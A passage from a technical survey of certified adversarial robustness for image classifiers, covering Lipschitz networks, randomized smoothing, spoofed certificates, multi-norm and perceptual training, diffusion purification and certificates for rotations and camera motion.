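In this formula, $X$ is the block's input, and $p$ is a learned signal that marks each position. The orthogonal matrices $R$ and $M$ mix the channels, and $b$ is a constant. The operation $S$ shifts a different one-sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. The function $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%, possibly because the network then lost information about the features' original positions.

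These operations work with low-precision arithmetic and need little computation for their size, so the researchers could train networks with one and two billion parameters. The table compares these networks' ImageNet results, in per cent, with those of earlier Lipschitz networks. BRONet is the network by Lai and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
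|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's reported gain of up to 8 points at radius 1 is the difference between its 22.4% and the 14.2% of LiResNet, the only baseline at that radius, which has about one-fortieth as many parameters. Randomized smoothing achieves well above 22.4% at the same radius. At 36/255, LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet, which was trained with extra generated images that LipNeXt did not use here.

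Larger networks helped, but with diminishing returns. Going from one to two billion parameters doubled the training time and added 1.3 points at radius 1. In a smaller test with 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling its depth from 64 to 128 blocks made almost no difference (26.9% and 26.8%).

### How the methods compare

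| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual norm | L-infinity | L2 | L2 |
| Typical radii | 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | 36/255 to 108/255 on CIFAR-10, up to 1 on ImageNet | 0.5 to 3 on ImageNet |
| Example of certified accuracy | 66.0% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 22.4% on ImageNet at 1 | 54.3% on ImageNet at 1 |
| Work per certificate | A few passes for intervals, 1,000 seconds or more for branch and bound | One pass | Often 10,000 to 100,000 passes |
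| Certainty | Proof, apart from rounding errors | Proof, apart from rounding errors | Correct with a stated probability, such as 99.9% |
| Demands on the network | Small size and certified training | Special layers throughout | Accuracy on noisy images |

The examples use different norms and datasets, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. A rough comparison is possible on CIFAR-10, where an L2 certificate needs a radius of about 0.435 to cover every L-infinity change of up to 2/255. The best LipNeXt network, trained with generated data, certified 55.8% of images at a slightly smaller radius of 0.424. The competition network certified 66.0% directly at 2/255, so a method designed for L-infinity changes is still the better choice against such changes.

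Smoothing is mathematically a Lipschitz method too. Brau and colleagues point out that with added noise, the vote share, after a suitable transformation, can change by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. This limit holds for any base classifier, including networks too large to verify directly.

The word "proof" in the table also needs a qualification, because the theorems assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Brau and colleagues describe a test of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, in which its program certified 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58. Attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed. A common source of such errors is a procedure that approaches a layer's constant from below, since stopping early makes the estimate of $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Procedures that approach the constant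 from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on low-precision arithmetic throughout training.

### Why certified accuracy is still lower than robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the results above is 35.5%, while the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues kept about 74% accuracy under attack. Loose proofs explain little of this gap. The MTL-IBP network had 35.4% certified accuracy and 36.0% accuracy under attack, so a perfect verification program could certify at most another 0.6% of the images.

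Certified training itself explains a larger part of the gap. Using the same network design, Mao and colleagues reached 42.5% accuracy under attack with EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training. This is about seven points above the best certified result for that design. The remaining gap of more than 30 points separates their EDAC network from the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained with 300 million generated images. To close it, certified training would have to benefit as much from larger networks and more data as adversarial training does, but interval errors grow with depth and larger networks take longer to verify.

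More training data helps Lipschitz networks. Adding generated images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters from 43.3% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training data adds about five percentage points.

Loose proofs matter more for Lipschitz networks. At the same radius, the accuracy under attack of the network by Lai and colleagues was 22 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. This is partly because a single constant has to bound how fast the scores change anywhere in the input space. If the scores change more slowly around a particular photograph, the certificate underestimates the distance to the nearest change of prediction.

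The restriction on architecture is another obstacle. In a transformer's attention layers, the weights applied to an input depend on that input. A layer's sensitivity can therefore grow without limit as inputs get larger, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have designed replacements for these layers, but Brau and colleagues know of no Lipschitz transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

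The limit on the Lipschitz constant may not itself prevent high accuracy. Some Lipschitz architectures can provably approximate any function with the same constant arbitrarily well. The proof covers only functions with one output, whereas an image classifier has one per class. It also does not show that training can find the right weights.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep an ordinary, accurate classifier and certify that a detector will reject attacks on it. If a change of size $\varepsilon$ alters the prediction, the new margin can be at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, so rejecting every image with a margin no larger than this stops all successful attacks within that distance. But a valid Lipschitz bound $L$ for an ordinary network is too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues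 instead estimate $L$ near each image, which means that only some of the rejections have a guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, one of their detectors also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced that share to 32.2%.

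## What does a certificate rule out, and what does it leave open?

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same within some distance of an image, but not that the prediction is right or that it changes when it should. For example, a classifier that labels every image "goose" has an infinite true robustness radius around each one, because its prediction never changes.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a random version of this classifier that gives one class 75% of the votes on every image. Randomized smoothing would certify every image at a radius of 0.67 times the noise level σ. They point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of prediction, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the original prediction is correct.

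Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a constant classifier would score 0.1% on 1,000 equally common classes. It can still score well on another common measure, the average certified radius, which averages the radii over all test images and counts wrong predictions as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can reach an arbitrarily large average radius with enough noisy copies.

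One paper gives an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. A constant classifier is right on half of the images. A better classifier is right on all of them, and it classifies 90% of each image's noisy copies correctly. With 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier has an average certified radius of about 1.9, while the better one has about 1.3. The training methods tested in the paper raised the average partly by doing worse on difficult images than ordinary training with noise.

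### Source-side and target-side certificates

For blind spots, it matters which image has the certificate. Suppose a search starts at a photograph of a goose and moves towards a photograph of a terrier. A certificate at the goose guarantees that nearby images are also classified as "goose". The search has to keep that classification as it moves, so the certificate doesn't obstruct it. The earlier estimate of the starting RMSE (0.385) puts two ImageNet photographs about 149 apart in L2 distance, so the first 1% step of Level Set Traversal (LST) covers about 1.5 and would leave a ball of radius 1.

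If the classifier correctly labels the terrier and the certified radius there is *R*, every image within *R* also gets the label "terrier". A blind spot has the label "goose", so it must be farther away than *R*, whatever path the search takes and however many steps it uses. The same certificate rules out all 999 other classes within *R*.

The blind spot may have a certificate too, with radius *r*. On the straight line between the two images, the part within *R* of the terrier is all "terrier" and the part within *r* of the blind spot is all "goose". These parts cannot overlap, so the distance *D* between the images satisfies

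$$D \ge R + r$$

If the terrier has a radius of 1 and the blind spot is 3.1 away, the blind spot's own radius can be at most 2.1.

The protection covers only images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies. The largest network in *LipNeXt* has a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 1, so more than three-quarters of the test images have no such protection.

Some Lipschitz networks extend the guarantee to images that nobody has tested. Cullen and colleagues explain that these networks can abstain, and that any two images within a set distance of each other get the same label unless the network abstains on at least one. If the network labels one image a goose and another a terrier, the two must therefore be further apart than that distance.

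### How far away are the known blind spots?

Balasubramanian and colleagues report the distance between each LST output and its target as an RMSE. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the L2 distance. The factor is √150,528, or about 388, for an ImageNet image with values from 0 to 1, and about 55 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dataset | L2 distance to target | L-infinity distance |
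|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | ImageNet | 3.1 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 11.3 | 0.746 |
| DeiT-S, normal | ImageNet | 4.3 | 0.116 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 17.8 | 0.821 |
| WideResNet, normal | CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 0.071 |
| WideResNet, three adversarially trained versions | CIFAR-10 | 6.0–7.0 | 0.60–0.65 |

None of these networks has certificates, so the distances only indicate how large a certified radius would need to be to exclude similar blind spots. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies between 12% and 29% of images at a radius of 3, depending on the method. Even those certificates would narrowly fail to exclude an image at a distance of 3.1. The Lipschitz results stop at a radius of 1.

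However, the nearest blind spot is closer than 3.1. With larger steps of 5%, the search reached an RMSE of 0.004, which is an L2 distance of about 1.6. A certified radius of 2 would exclude blind spots at that distance.

The 11.3 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is far larger than the radii current methods can certify. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying a radius of 11.3 would require a σ of about 3, which is three times the full range of the pixel values.

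On CIFAR-10, the radii commonly used for Lipschitz networks go up to 108/255, or 0.42, less than half the distance for the normal network. The gap is similar in L-infinity distance. The normal network's outputs are on average about 18/255 from their targets, while the larger of the two usual limits for bound propagation is 8/255.

Larger radii would eventually cause the opposite problem. Tramèr and colleagues turned a picture of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple. If a classifier labelled the goldfinch correctly and had a certified radius above 19 there, it would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch too, much as the certified MNIST network kept its original labels for altered digits that people read differently. Noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch recognisable, so L2 certificates can rule out the nearest blind spots but not every error on pictures that people would still recognise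 as the target.

A Lipschitz limit keeps confident blind spots even further from the target. With an ordinary softmax, a confidence of 0.99 requires the top score to lead every other by at least ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, this lead gives a radius of at least 4.6/√2, or about 3.25. A picture that the network calls a goose with 0.99 confidence is therefore at least 3.25 from any terrier photograph that it labels correctly. This minimum no longer holds if developers multiply all the scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax, which raises the confidence without enlarging the radius.

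### What a Lipschitz limit leaves free

A Lipschitz constant sets a maximum for how much the output can change but no minimum. Balasubramanian and colleagues explain the difference using a linear model, $f(x) = Ax$. The singular values of the matrix $A$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest one is the Lipschitz constant. The smallest one gives the least that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For example, take

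$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

A linear model with singular values 1 and 0.01 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Changing the first input by 1 changes the output by 1, but changing the second by 1 changes it by only 0.01. The model is severely under-sensitive if the second input distinguishes a goose from a terrier, but the low sensitivity is useful if that input is the brightness of the background.

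Multiplying the matrix by 100 raises the smaller singular value to 1 but also the larger one to 100, which makes the model over-sensitive in the first direction. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this compromise inescapable when the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values is large. Lowering the Lipschitz limit alone does not reduce that ratio.

Orthogonal layers avoid the compromise because all their singular values are 1, so a chain of them loses no information. But an image classifier also needs non-linear steps, which can map different inputs to the same output even when they never increase the distance between inputs.

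*LipNeXt* takes the absolute value of three-quarters of its channels, which makes 0.5 and −0.5 identical. With four channels, three of which lose their sign, up to eight different inputs can give the same output. Sorting pairs of numbers, the usual alternative in Lipschitz networks, also merges inputs because (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (1, 2). *LipNeXt* includes a proof that pair sorting is equivalent to taking the absolute value of half the channels, with a rotation before and after.

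Its pooling step discards more information. For each channel, it replaces the values at all positions in the image with the square root of the sum of their squares, so (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0) both become 5. This operation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certificate remains valid, but the result no longer shows where the values were or whether they were negative.

Even without these steps, the network would have to discard directions because it turns 150,528 numbers into 1,000 class scores. Near any image where the scores are differentiable, a matrix *J* with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns describes how small changes affect them. The number of independent directions that leave every score unchanged, to a first approximation, is

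$$150{,}528 - \text{rank}(J) \ge 149{,}528$$

This is at least 99.3% of all directions. A matrix of this shape can have 1,000 singular values equal to 1, but it must map the remaining directions to zero.

These directions don't prove that a blind spot exists, because they are exact only for infinitely small changes and following them may never lead to a picture of a terrier. A good classifier also needs to ignore many differences, such as the pattern of grass behind a goose. The danger is that it also ignores differences that change the class. A Lipschitz limit does not prevent this, so a separate constraint is needed, such as the minimum sensitivity that some network designs guarantee.

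### Spoofed certificates

A target-side certificate helps only if we know the target's label is correct. Researchers know the labels of their test images, but the user of a deployed classifier sees only a picture, a predicted label and a radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an attacker can exploit this by altering an image so that the classifier gives it a wrong label and a large certified radius.

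Their Shadow Attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$L(x+\delta, \bar{y}) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\, D(\delta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for a chosen wrong class $\bar{y}$, and the λ values weight the penalties. $C$ penalises large overall changes in each colour channel, $TV$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the change, and $D$ penalises unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting change mostly lightens or darkens parts of the picture smoothly. It can be large in L2 distance without attracting attention, though Ghiasi and colleagues report no test with human viewers.

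The attack on randomized smoothing averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would assign as many copies as possible to the wrong class. In one example, the classifier labeled an altered photograph of a black swan "hook", with a large certified radius. The table compares the average certified radii of natural and altered images.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Altered images |
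|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper claims that the altered images have larger average radii in general, but on ImageNet their average is larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because the researchers tried only ten wrong classes per image to save computation. Even so, a radius of 0.64 would look reassuring to a user who did not know the true label.

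The attack also worked on deterministic certificates. Ghiasi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. On average, the smaller networks certified correct labels for 28% of natural images and wrong labels for 33% of altered images. At a limit of 2/255, the paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15%, but its table implies 46% to 50%.

These certificates are still true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because the predictions are constant around the altered images. The attack moves the image out of the region where its original label is certified and into one where a wrong label is certified. By the inequality above, an attacker who wants a wrong certificate of radius *r* must change a correctly certified image by at least *R* + *r*, which is about 1.12 for the CIFAR-10 averages at σ = 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a change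 of that size moves each value by only about five steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Larger correct certificates would require larger changes, but current radii still allow subtle ones.

A spoofed image resembles a blind spot because people see a swan and the classifier confidently reports a hook. But Ghiasi and colleagues did not test whether a high-confidence path connects the spoofed image to a real photograph of a hook.

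Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) extended the attack in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* by concentrating the changes in particular regions of ImageNet photographs. They describe the changes as imperceptible and report certificates for the wrong class with larger radii than those for the original class, including against DensePure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove noise.

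Certificates can also help attackers find ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker who can see the certified radius doesn't need to search inside it. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues present an attack that uses this information. It produced the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also argue that the absence of a certificate is currently more informative than its presence.

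One defence of certificates is that they were never meant to cover such large changes. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, explicitly state that their detector offers no guarantee against attacks beyond the declared L2 limit. The detector rejects images with small margins, so a spoofed image with a large margin would probably pass. A certificate of radius 1 does rule out that someone made the image by taking one with a different prediction and changing it by less than 1, but the user cannot tell whether someone made a larger change.

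### No test on certified networks

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested no certified networks, and none of the later studies described here reports running LST on one. How close blind spots come to their targets in certified networks is therefore unknown, beyond the minimum distance that the certificates guarantee. Lipschitz networks provide the gradients that LST needs, so the algorithm should run on them unmodified. Smoothed classifiers would take far more computation, because each gradient would have to be averaged over many noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies per step, a 400-step search would require 40,000 gradient calculations for each pair of images.

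## Which defences hold against changes they were not built for?

A certificate with an L2 radius of 1 gives no guarantee for a photograph rotated by ten degrees, because the rotation usually changes the image by an L2 distance much greater than 1. Adversarial training has a similar limit in practice. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was about 49% under that kind of attack, about 19% under L2 changes of up to 1, and about 5% when the attack moved pixels slightly. Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST that a larger radius can do as much damage as a different norm.

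Part of the problem is that L2 and L∞ limits allow different kinds of change. An L2 limit of 1 lets an attacker move one colour value from 0 to 1, about 32 times further than an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. But when every pixel changes, an L2 guarantee covers only very small changes to each, as with the smoothing certificates.

Even a different noise level can change which defence looks better. *R-Blur*, the method in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), blurs an image more strongly away from a chosen point, roughly as human vision does. The researchers compared it with ordinary training on noisy images, using noise of 0.125 for both. R-Blur had the higher certified accuracy except when the test conditions matched the noise-trained network's training. The researchers computed the certificates on only 200 images.

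Protection against a single norm also takes a lot of computation, and a defence that has to cover several kinds of change starts from that baseline. Brau and colleagues estimate that training the best CIFAR-10 network, which keeps 74% accuracy under attack, takes more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A published scaling law predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

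### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once, using either the average or the highest of their losses for each image. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tried both and found that no network trained on several attacks matched the networks trained on each attack separately. They also proved that a trade-off between norms must exist in a simple statistical model. On MNIST, training against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together gave only 50% accuracy. The network had learned to round pixel values towards black or white, which left the L1 and L2 attacks without useful gradients during training.

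Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the norms in a single attack that computes the best step under each norm and takes the one that raises the loss most. The resulting defence classified 47.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under all the attacks, with limits of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1 distance. Earlier methods had reached 40.6%. Jiang and Singh's *RAMP* (2024) reported up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet for the same three norms.

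Protection against two norms can extend to a third. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier withstands every L1 change of up to 12 and every L-infinity change of up to 8/255. Any L2 change smaller than about 0.22 falls inside one of these two regions, so the classifier withstands it too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Provable Robustness Against All Adversarial l_p-Perturbations for p ≥ 1*, showed that the guarantee grows if the classifier is linear in the neighbourhood. The set of safe images is then convex, so it also contains every blend of a safe L1 change with a safe L-infinity change. The guaranteed L2 radius is

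$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{k + \alpha^2}}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} = k + \alpha$$

where $k$ is a whole number and $\alpha$ is the remaining fraction. In the example, $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$ is 382.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.61. This is nearly three times the radius without the assumption. But the argument gives nothing for rotations or changes of colour, which can lie far outside all of these regions.

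Xu and Singh went the other way and narrowed the threat model. They assumed that an attacker must apply the same change to every image, as someone might with a sticker on a camera lens. Training against such an attacker means reducing

$$\max_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+u), y)\big]$$

The worst-case loss from a single change $u$ shared by all images is never larger than the usual worst-case loss, in which the attacker picks a new $u$ for each image. The training method finds a harmful change for each image in a batch, then trains the classifier on each image with the changes found for the others, but not its own. This raised accuracy on unaltered images by up to 10.3% compared with standard certified training. Certified accuracy against shared changes was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for a method that trains on attacks without bounds. The method assumes that the attacker cannot tailor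 the change to one image, and the training deliberately leaves out such changes.

### Replacing the norm with a learned distance

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace the list of norms with one measure of visual similarity. They used LPIPS, the measure of visual difference from the blind-spot experiments:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ contains the normalised activations from several layers. Perceptual adversarial training looks for the altered image $x'$ that raises the classifier's loss most while $d(x, x')$ stays below a limit, then trains the classifier on that image with the original label. The assumption is that most changes people would not notice fall within this limit, whatever their type. The researchers checked this with human viewers and found that LPIPS predicted fairly well which attacks people could see.

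Their best CIFAR-10 version used AlexNet to measure the distance. It classified about 28% of images correctly no matter which of the four test attacks was applied, though it had trained on none of them. Two of the attacks changed pixel values, each under a different norm, one moved pixels, and one changed colours. A network trained on all four, using the attack with the highest loss for each image, reached about 21%, and one trained on L-infinity attacks reached about 1%.

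The wider defence was less accurate than the L-infinity network, both on unaltered images (about 72% compared with 87%) and under the L-infinity attack (about 29% compared with 49%). A user who knows that attackers will make only small pixel changes would be better off with the narrower defence.

LPIPS is also a neural network, so an attacker can exploit its errors. Some changes that people barely notice produce a large LPIPS distance, which puts them outside the training limit. Other changes look substantial but produce a small distance. If such a change alters the true class, training teaches the classifier to ignore it, which is the same conflict that Tramèr and colleagues described for norm balls. LPIPS includes early layers, which makes this second error less likely than with a distance based only on the last layer, where people found metamers hardest to recognise.

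### When robustness carries over in theory

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked when training against one set of changes (the source threat model) should help against a larger, unknown set (the target threat model). Their answer depends on how much a network's features vary.

Let $h(x)$ be the features of an image, and suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the features. If the target set $T(x)$ contains every change in the source set, the average worst-case losses satisfy

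$$L_T - L_S \le K \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \Big]$$

This holds because any altered image in $T(x)$ has features within the bracketed distance of the original's, so its loss exceeds the original's by at most $K$ times that distance. The original belongs to the source set, so the worst loss in that set is at least as high as the original's loss.

The bracketed quantity is the variation of the features. Nobody can calculate it for an unforeseen attack, so Dai and colleagues also assume that small variation over the source set implies reasonably small variation over the target set. This holds exactly for a linear feature extractor when both sets use the same norm, since doubling the radius doubles the variation. It can fail badly for a new kind of change. For example, the feature $h = x_1 + 10x_2$ varies by 0.2 if the source attacker can change only $x_1$,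 by up to 0.1 either way. It varies by 2.2 if the target attacker can also change $x_2$ by the same amount, and training that never changes $x_2$ would not reveal this.

During training, variation regularization penalizes the largest difference between a network's features for two altered versions of the same image. Dai and colleagues found that it often improved accuracy under attacks the network had not trained on, and worked best when combined with perceptual adversarial training.

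The penalty is smallest for a network that gives every image the same features, so minimizing it encourages excessive invariance. The classification loss prevents complete collapse because training images of different classes need different labels. Between those images, however, the bound favours less variation whether or not the true class changes. Dai and colleagues' theory therefore covers only one of the two failures.

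### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the attack from the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) presented in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, adds Gaussian noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many steps. The added noise should mask the attacker's change, and the diffusion model should restore an ordinary photograph. The procedure does not refer to a norm, so it could in principle work against any small change. Nie and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks of 8/255.

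The noise alone does not erase such an attack. A full-size change at this limit has an L2 size of 1.74, while randomized smoothing with noise of 0.2 and 100,000 copies could certify a radius of at most about 0.76. More noise would hide the change better but also destroy more of the picture. The defence therefore depends on how the diffusion model responds to an attacker who knows about it.

Testing that response is difficult because the attacker needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and because the result depends on random noise. Nie and colleagues used an approximate gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, calculated gradients through a shortened version of the process and averaged them over many random runs. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy with the same type of classifier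 fell to about 47%. In *DiffAttack* (2023), Kang, Song and Li also attacked the intermediate steps and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet.

In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that even these tests were too lenient. They found errors in the gradient calculations of earlier work and objected to judging each altered image by a single random purification. If an image fools the system in 20% of purifications, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies helped, but they also found changes that defeated the vote. They conclude that a gradient-based attack in effect steers the diffusion model, so that the "cleaned" image itself belongs to the wrong class.

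Certified purification, such as DensePure, avoids the uncertainty about gradients, but only within its certified radius. DensePure remained the most effective of the three certified defences that Vo and colleagues attacked. They found it harder to spoof a certificate for a label they chose than for any wrong label.

Recent defences for vision-language models use simpler cleaning steps. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) averages neighbouring pixels and then shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly. In one of the paper's examples, with LLaVA-1.5, moving an attacked image sideways by three pixels restored the right answer, but moving it by 14 pixels did not. The model divides images into patches 14 pixels wide, so a 14-pixel shift keeps the attacker's pattern aligned with the patches.

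On a set of questions about photographs, an attack with a limit of 4/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 76.4% to 30.3%. The defence raised it to 69.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than a point. The attacker had full access to the model but designed the attack without the defence in place, so this test measures how easily the defence disrupts a finished attack. Chen and colleagues also report improvements against attacks that take the defence into account, which is the more relevant comparison for a system in use.

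### How defences fare on unfamiliar changes

Benchmarks can show how much protection carries over if developers do not tune their defences on the test attacks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA for this purpose in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (first version 2019). It includes 18 new attacks outside the usual norms, such as snow, wood grain, elastic distortion and a kaleidoscope pattern. Each attack has adjustable hidden values, such as the position and strength of the snow. The program optimises these values by gradient steps to mislead the classifier, so the test measures robustness to the worst snow it can find rather than to average snow.

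Kaufmann and colleagues found that existing robustness measures did not reflect performance on these attacks, and that some alternative training methods did better than the standard ones.

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved over time, but under the worst combination of type and strength, every model did worse than random guessing. That result depends on the strongest attacks, which may leave the original object unclear in some images.

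*OODRobustBench*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), also tests changes in the images themselves. The researchers attacked 706 robust models on images from 23 sources that differed from the original test set, including newly collected photographs and pictures with noise, blur or bad weather. They also used six attacks not used in training. Robustness usually fell sharply, but models that were more robust on the original test also tended to be more robust after the shift, in a nearly linear relationship.

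This seems to conflict with the findings from ImageNet-UA, but the two benchmarks use different attacks and models, and a correlation across hundreds of models can have large exceptions. The correlation also describes how models rank more than how robust they are, so a higher-ranked model may still have poor robustness. Li and colleagues predicted from the fitted lines that existing methods would remain far from fully robust after a shift, even if they were perfectly robust on the original test.

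All three benchmarks count the original label as correct. A classifier would therefore get credit for keeping its answer even if the picture had changed to show something else, so a good score is no evidence that a model has fewer blind spots.

### Certificates for rotation and scaling

A rotation changes thousands of pixel values, but a single number, the angle, determines all of them. This makes it possible to prove that a classifier is robust to rotation, even when a proof covering a norm ball large enough to contain the rotated image would be infeasible.

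DeepG, the method of Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, works as follows:

1. Choose a range of angles, such as −5 to 5 degrees.
2. For each pixel, calculate its value at a sample of angles and fit one straight line above these values and one below.
3. Search for the angle at which the true value crosses a line by the most, and move the line far enough to remove the violation. A limit on how fast the value can change with the angle ensures that no violation between the tested angles goes unnoticed.
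4. Pass the lines to a bound-propagation program, which checks the classifier for all angles in the range.

The lines matter because every pixel depends on the same angle. Separate intervals for each pixel would include combinations of pixel values that no rotation can produce, which is also why interval bounds are loose inside a network.

The certified training method in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* builds a check into the training loss. The check ran 60 to 42,600 times faster per image than the previous best program, and the researchers used it on networks for digits, small photographs and self-driving data.

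Smoothing can also use random transformations instead of noise. This is easiest when two transformations combine into one of the same type. For example, blurring an image with a Gaussian of variance $a$ and then with one of variance $b$ is the same as blurring it once with variance $a+b$. An attacker's blur therefore only shifts the distribution of random blurs, much as a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies in ordinary smoothing.

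Rotating an image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle. Rotated pixels usually land between grid points, so the program has to estimate their values from their neighbours, and two rotations introduce different errors from one. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) therefore bounds this error and adds a second layer of smoothing to account for it. The bound depends on details that have little to do with the classifier. Rotation brings unknown content into the corners, so the method ignores everything outside a central circle. The method also blurs the image slightly, and without the blur the certification rate in one test fell to 0.11. When the researchers added the circle to DeepG, it verified one more MNIST image but significantly fewer CIFAR-10 images.

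Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) certifies robustness to rotation by checking many angles and bounding how much the image can change between them. It reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, but this guarantee does not cover larger rotations.

When a camera moves through a room, near objects shift further in the picture than distant ones, so the change is more than a rotation. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* notes that certificates based on sampling can occasionally be false, and replaces them with deterministic bounds over the camera's position. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a direct formula from the camera's pose to each pixel value. A homography describes exactly how the image of a flat scene changes when the camera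 moves, so the method suits a runway seen from an aircraft, one of the paper's test cases. The method was up to 89% faster than earlier work, with bounds up to 7% tighter. It also revealed systematic weaknesses to camera movement in networks from the verification competition, whose usual tasks involve small changes to pixel values.

### Certificates for patches

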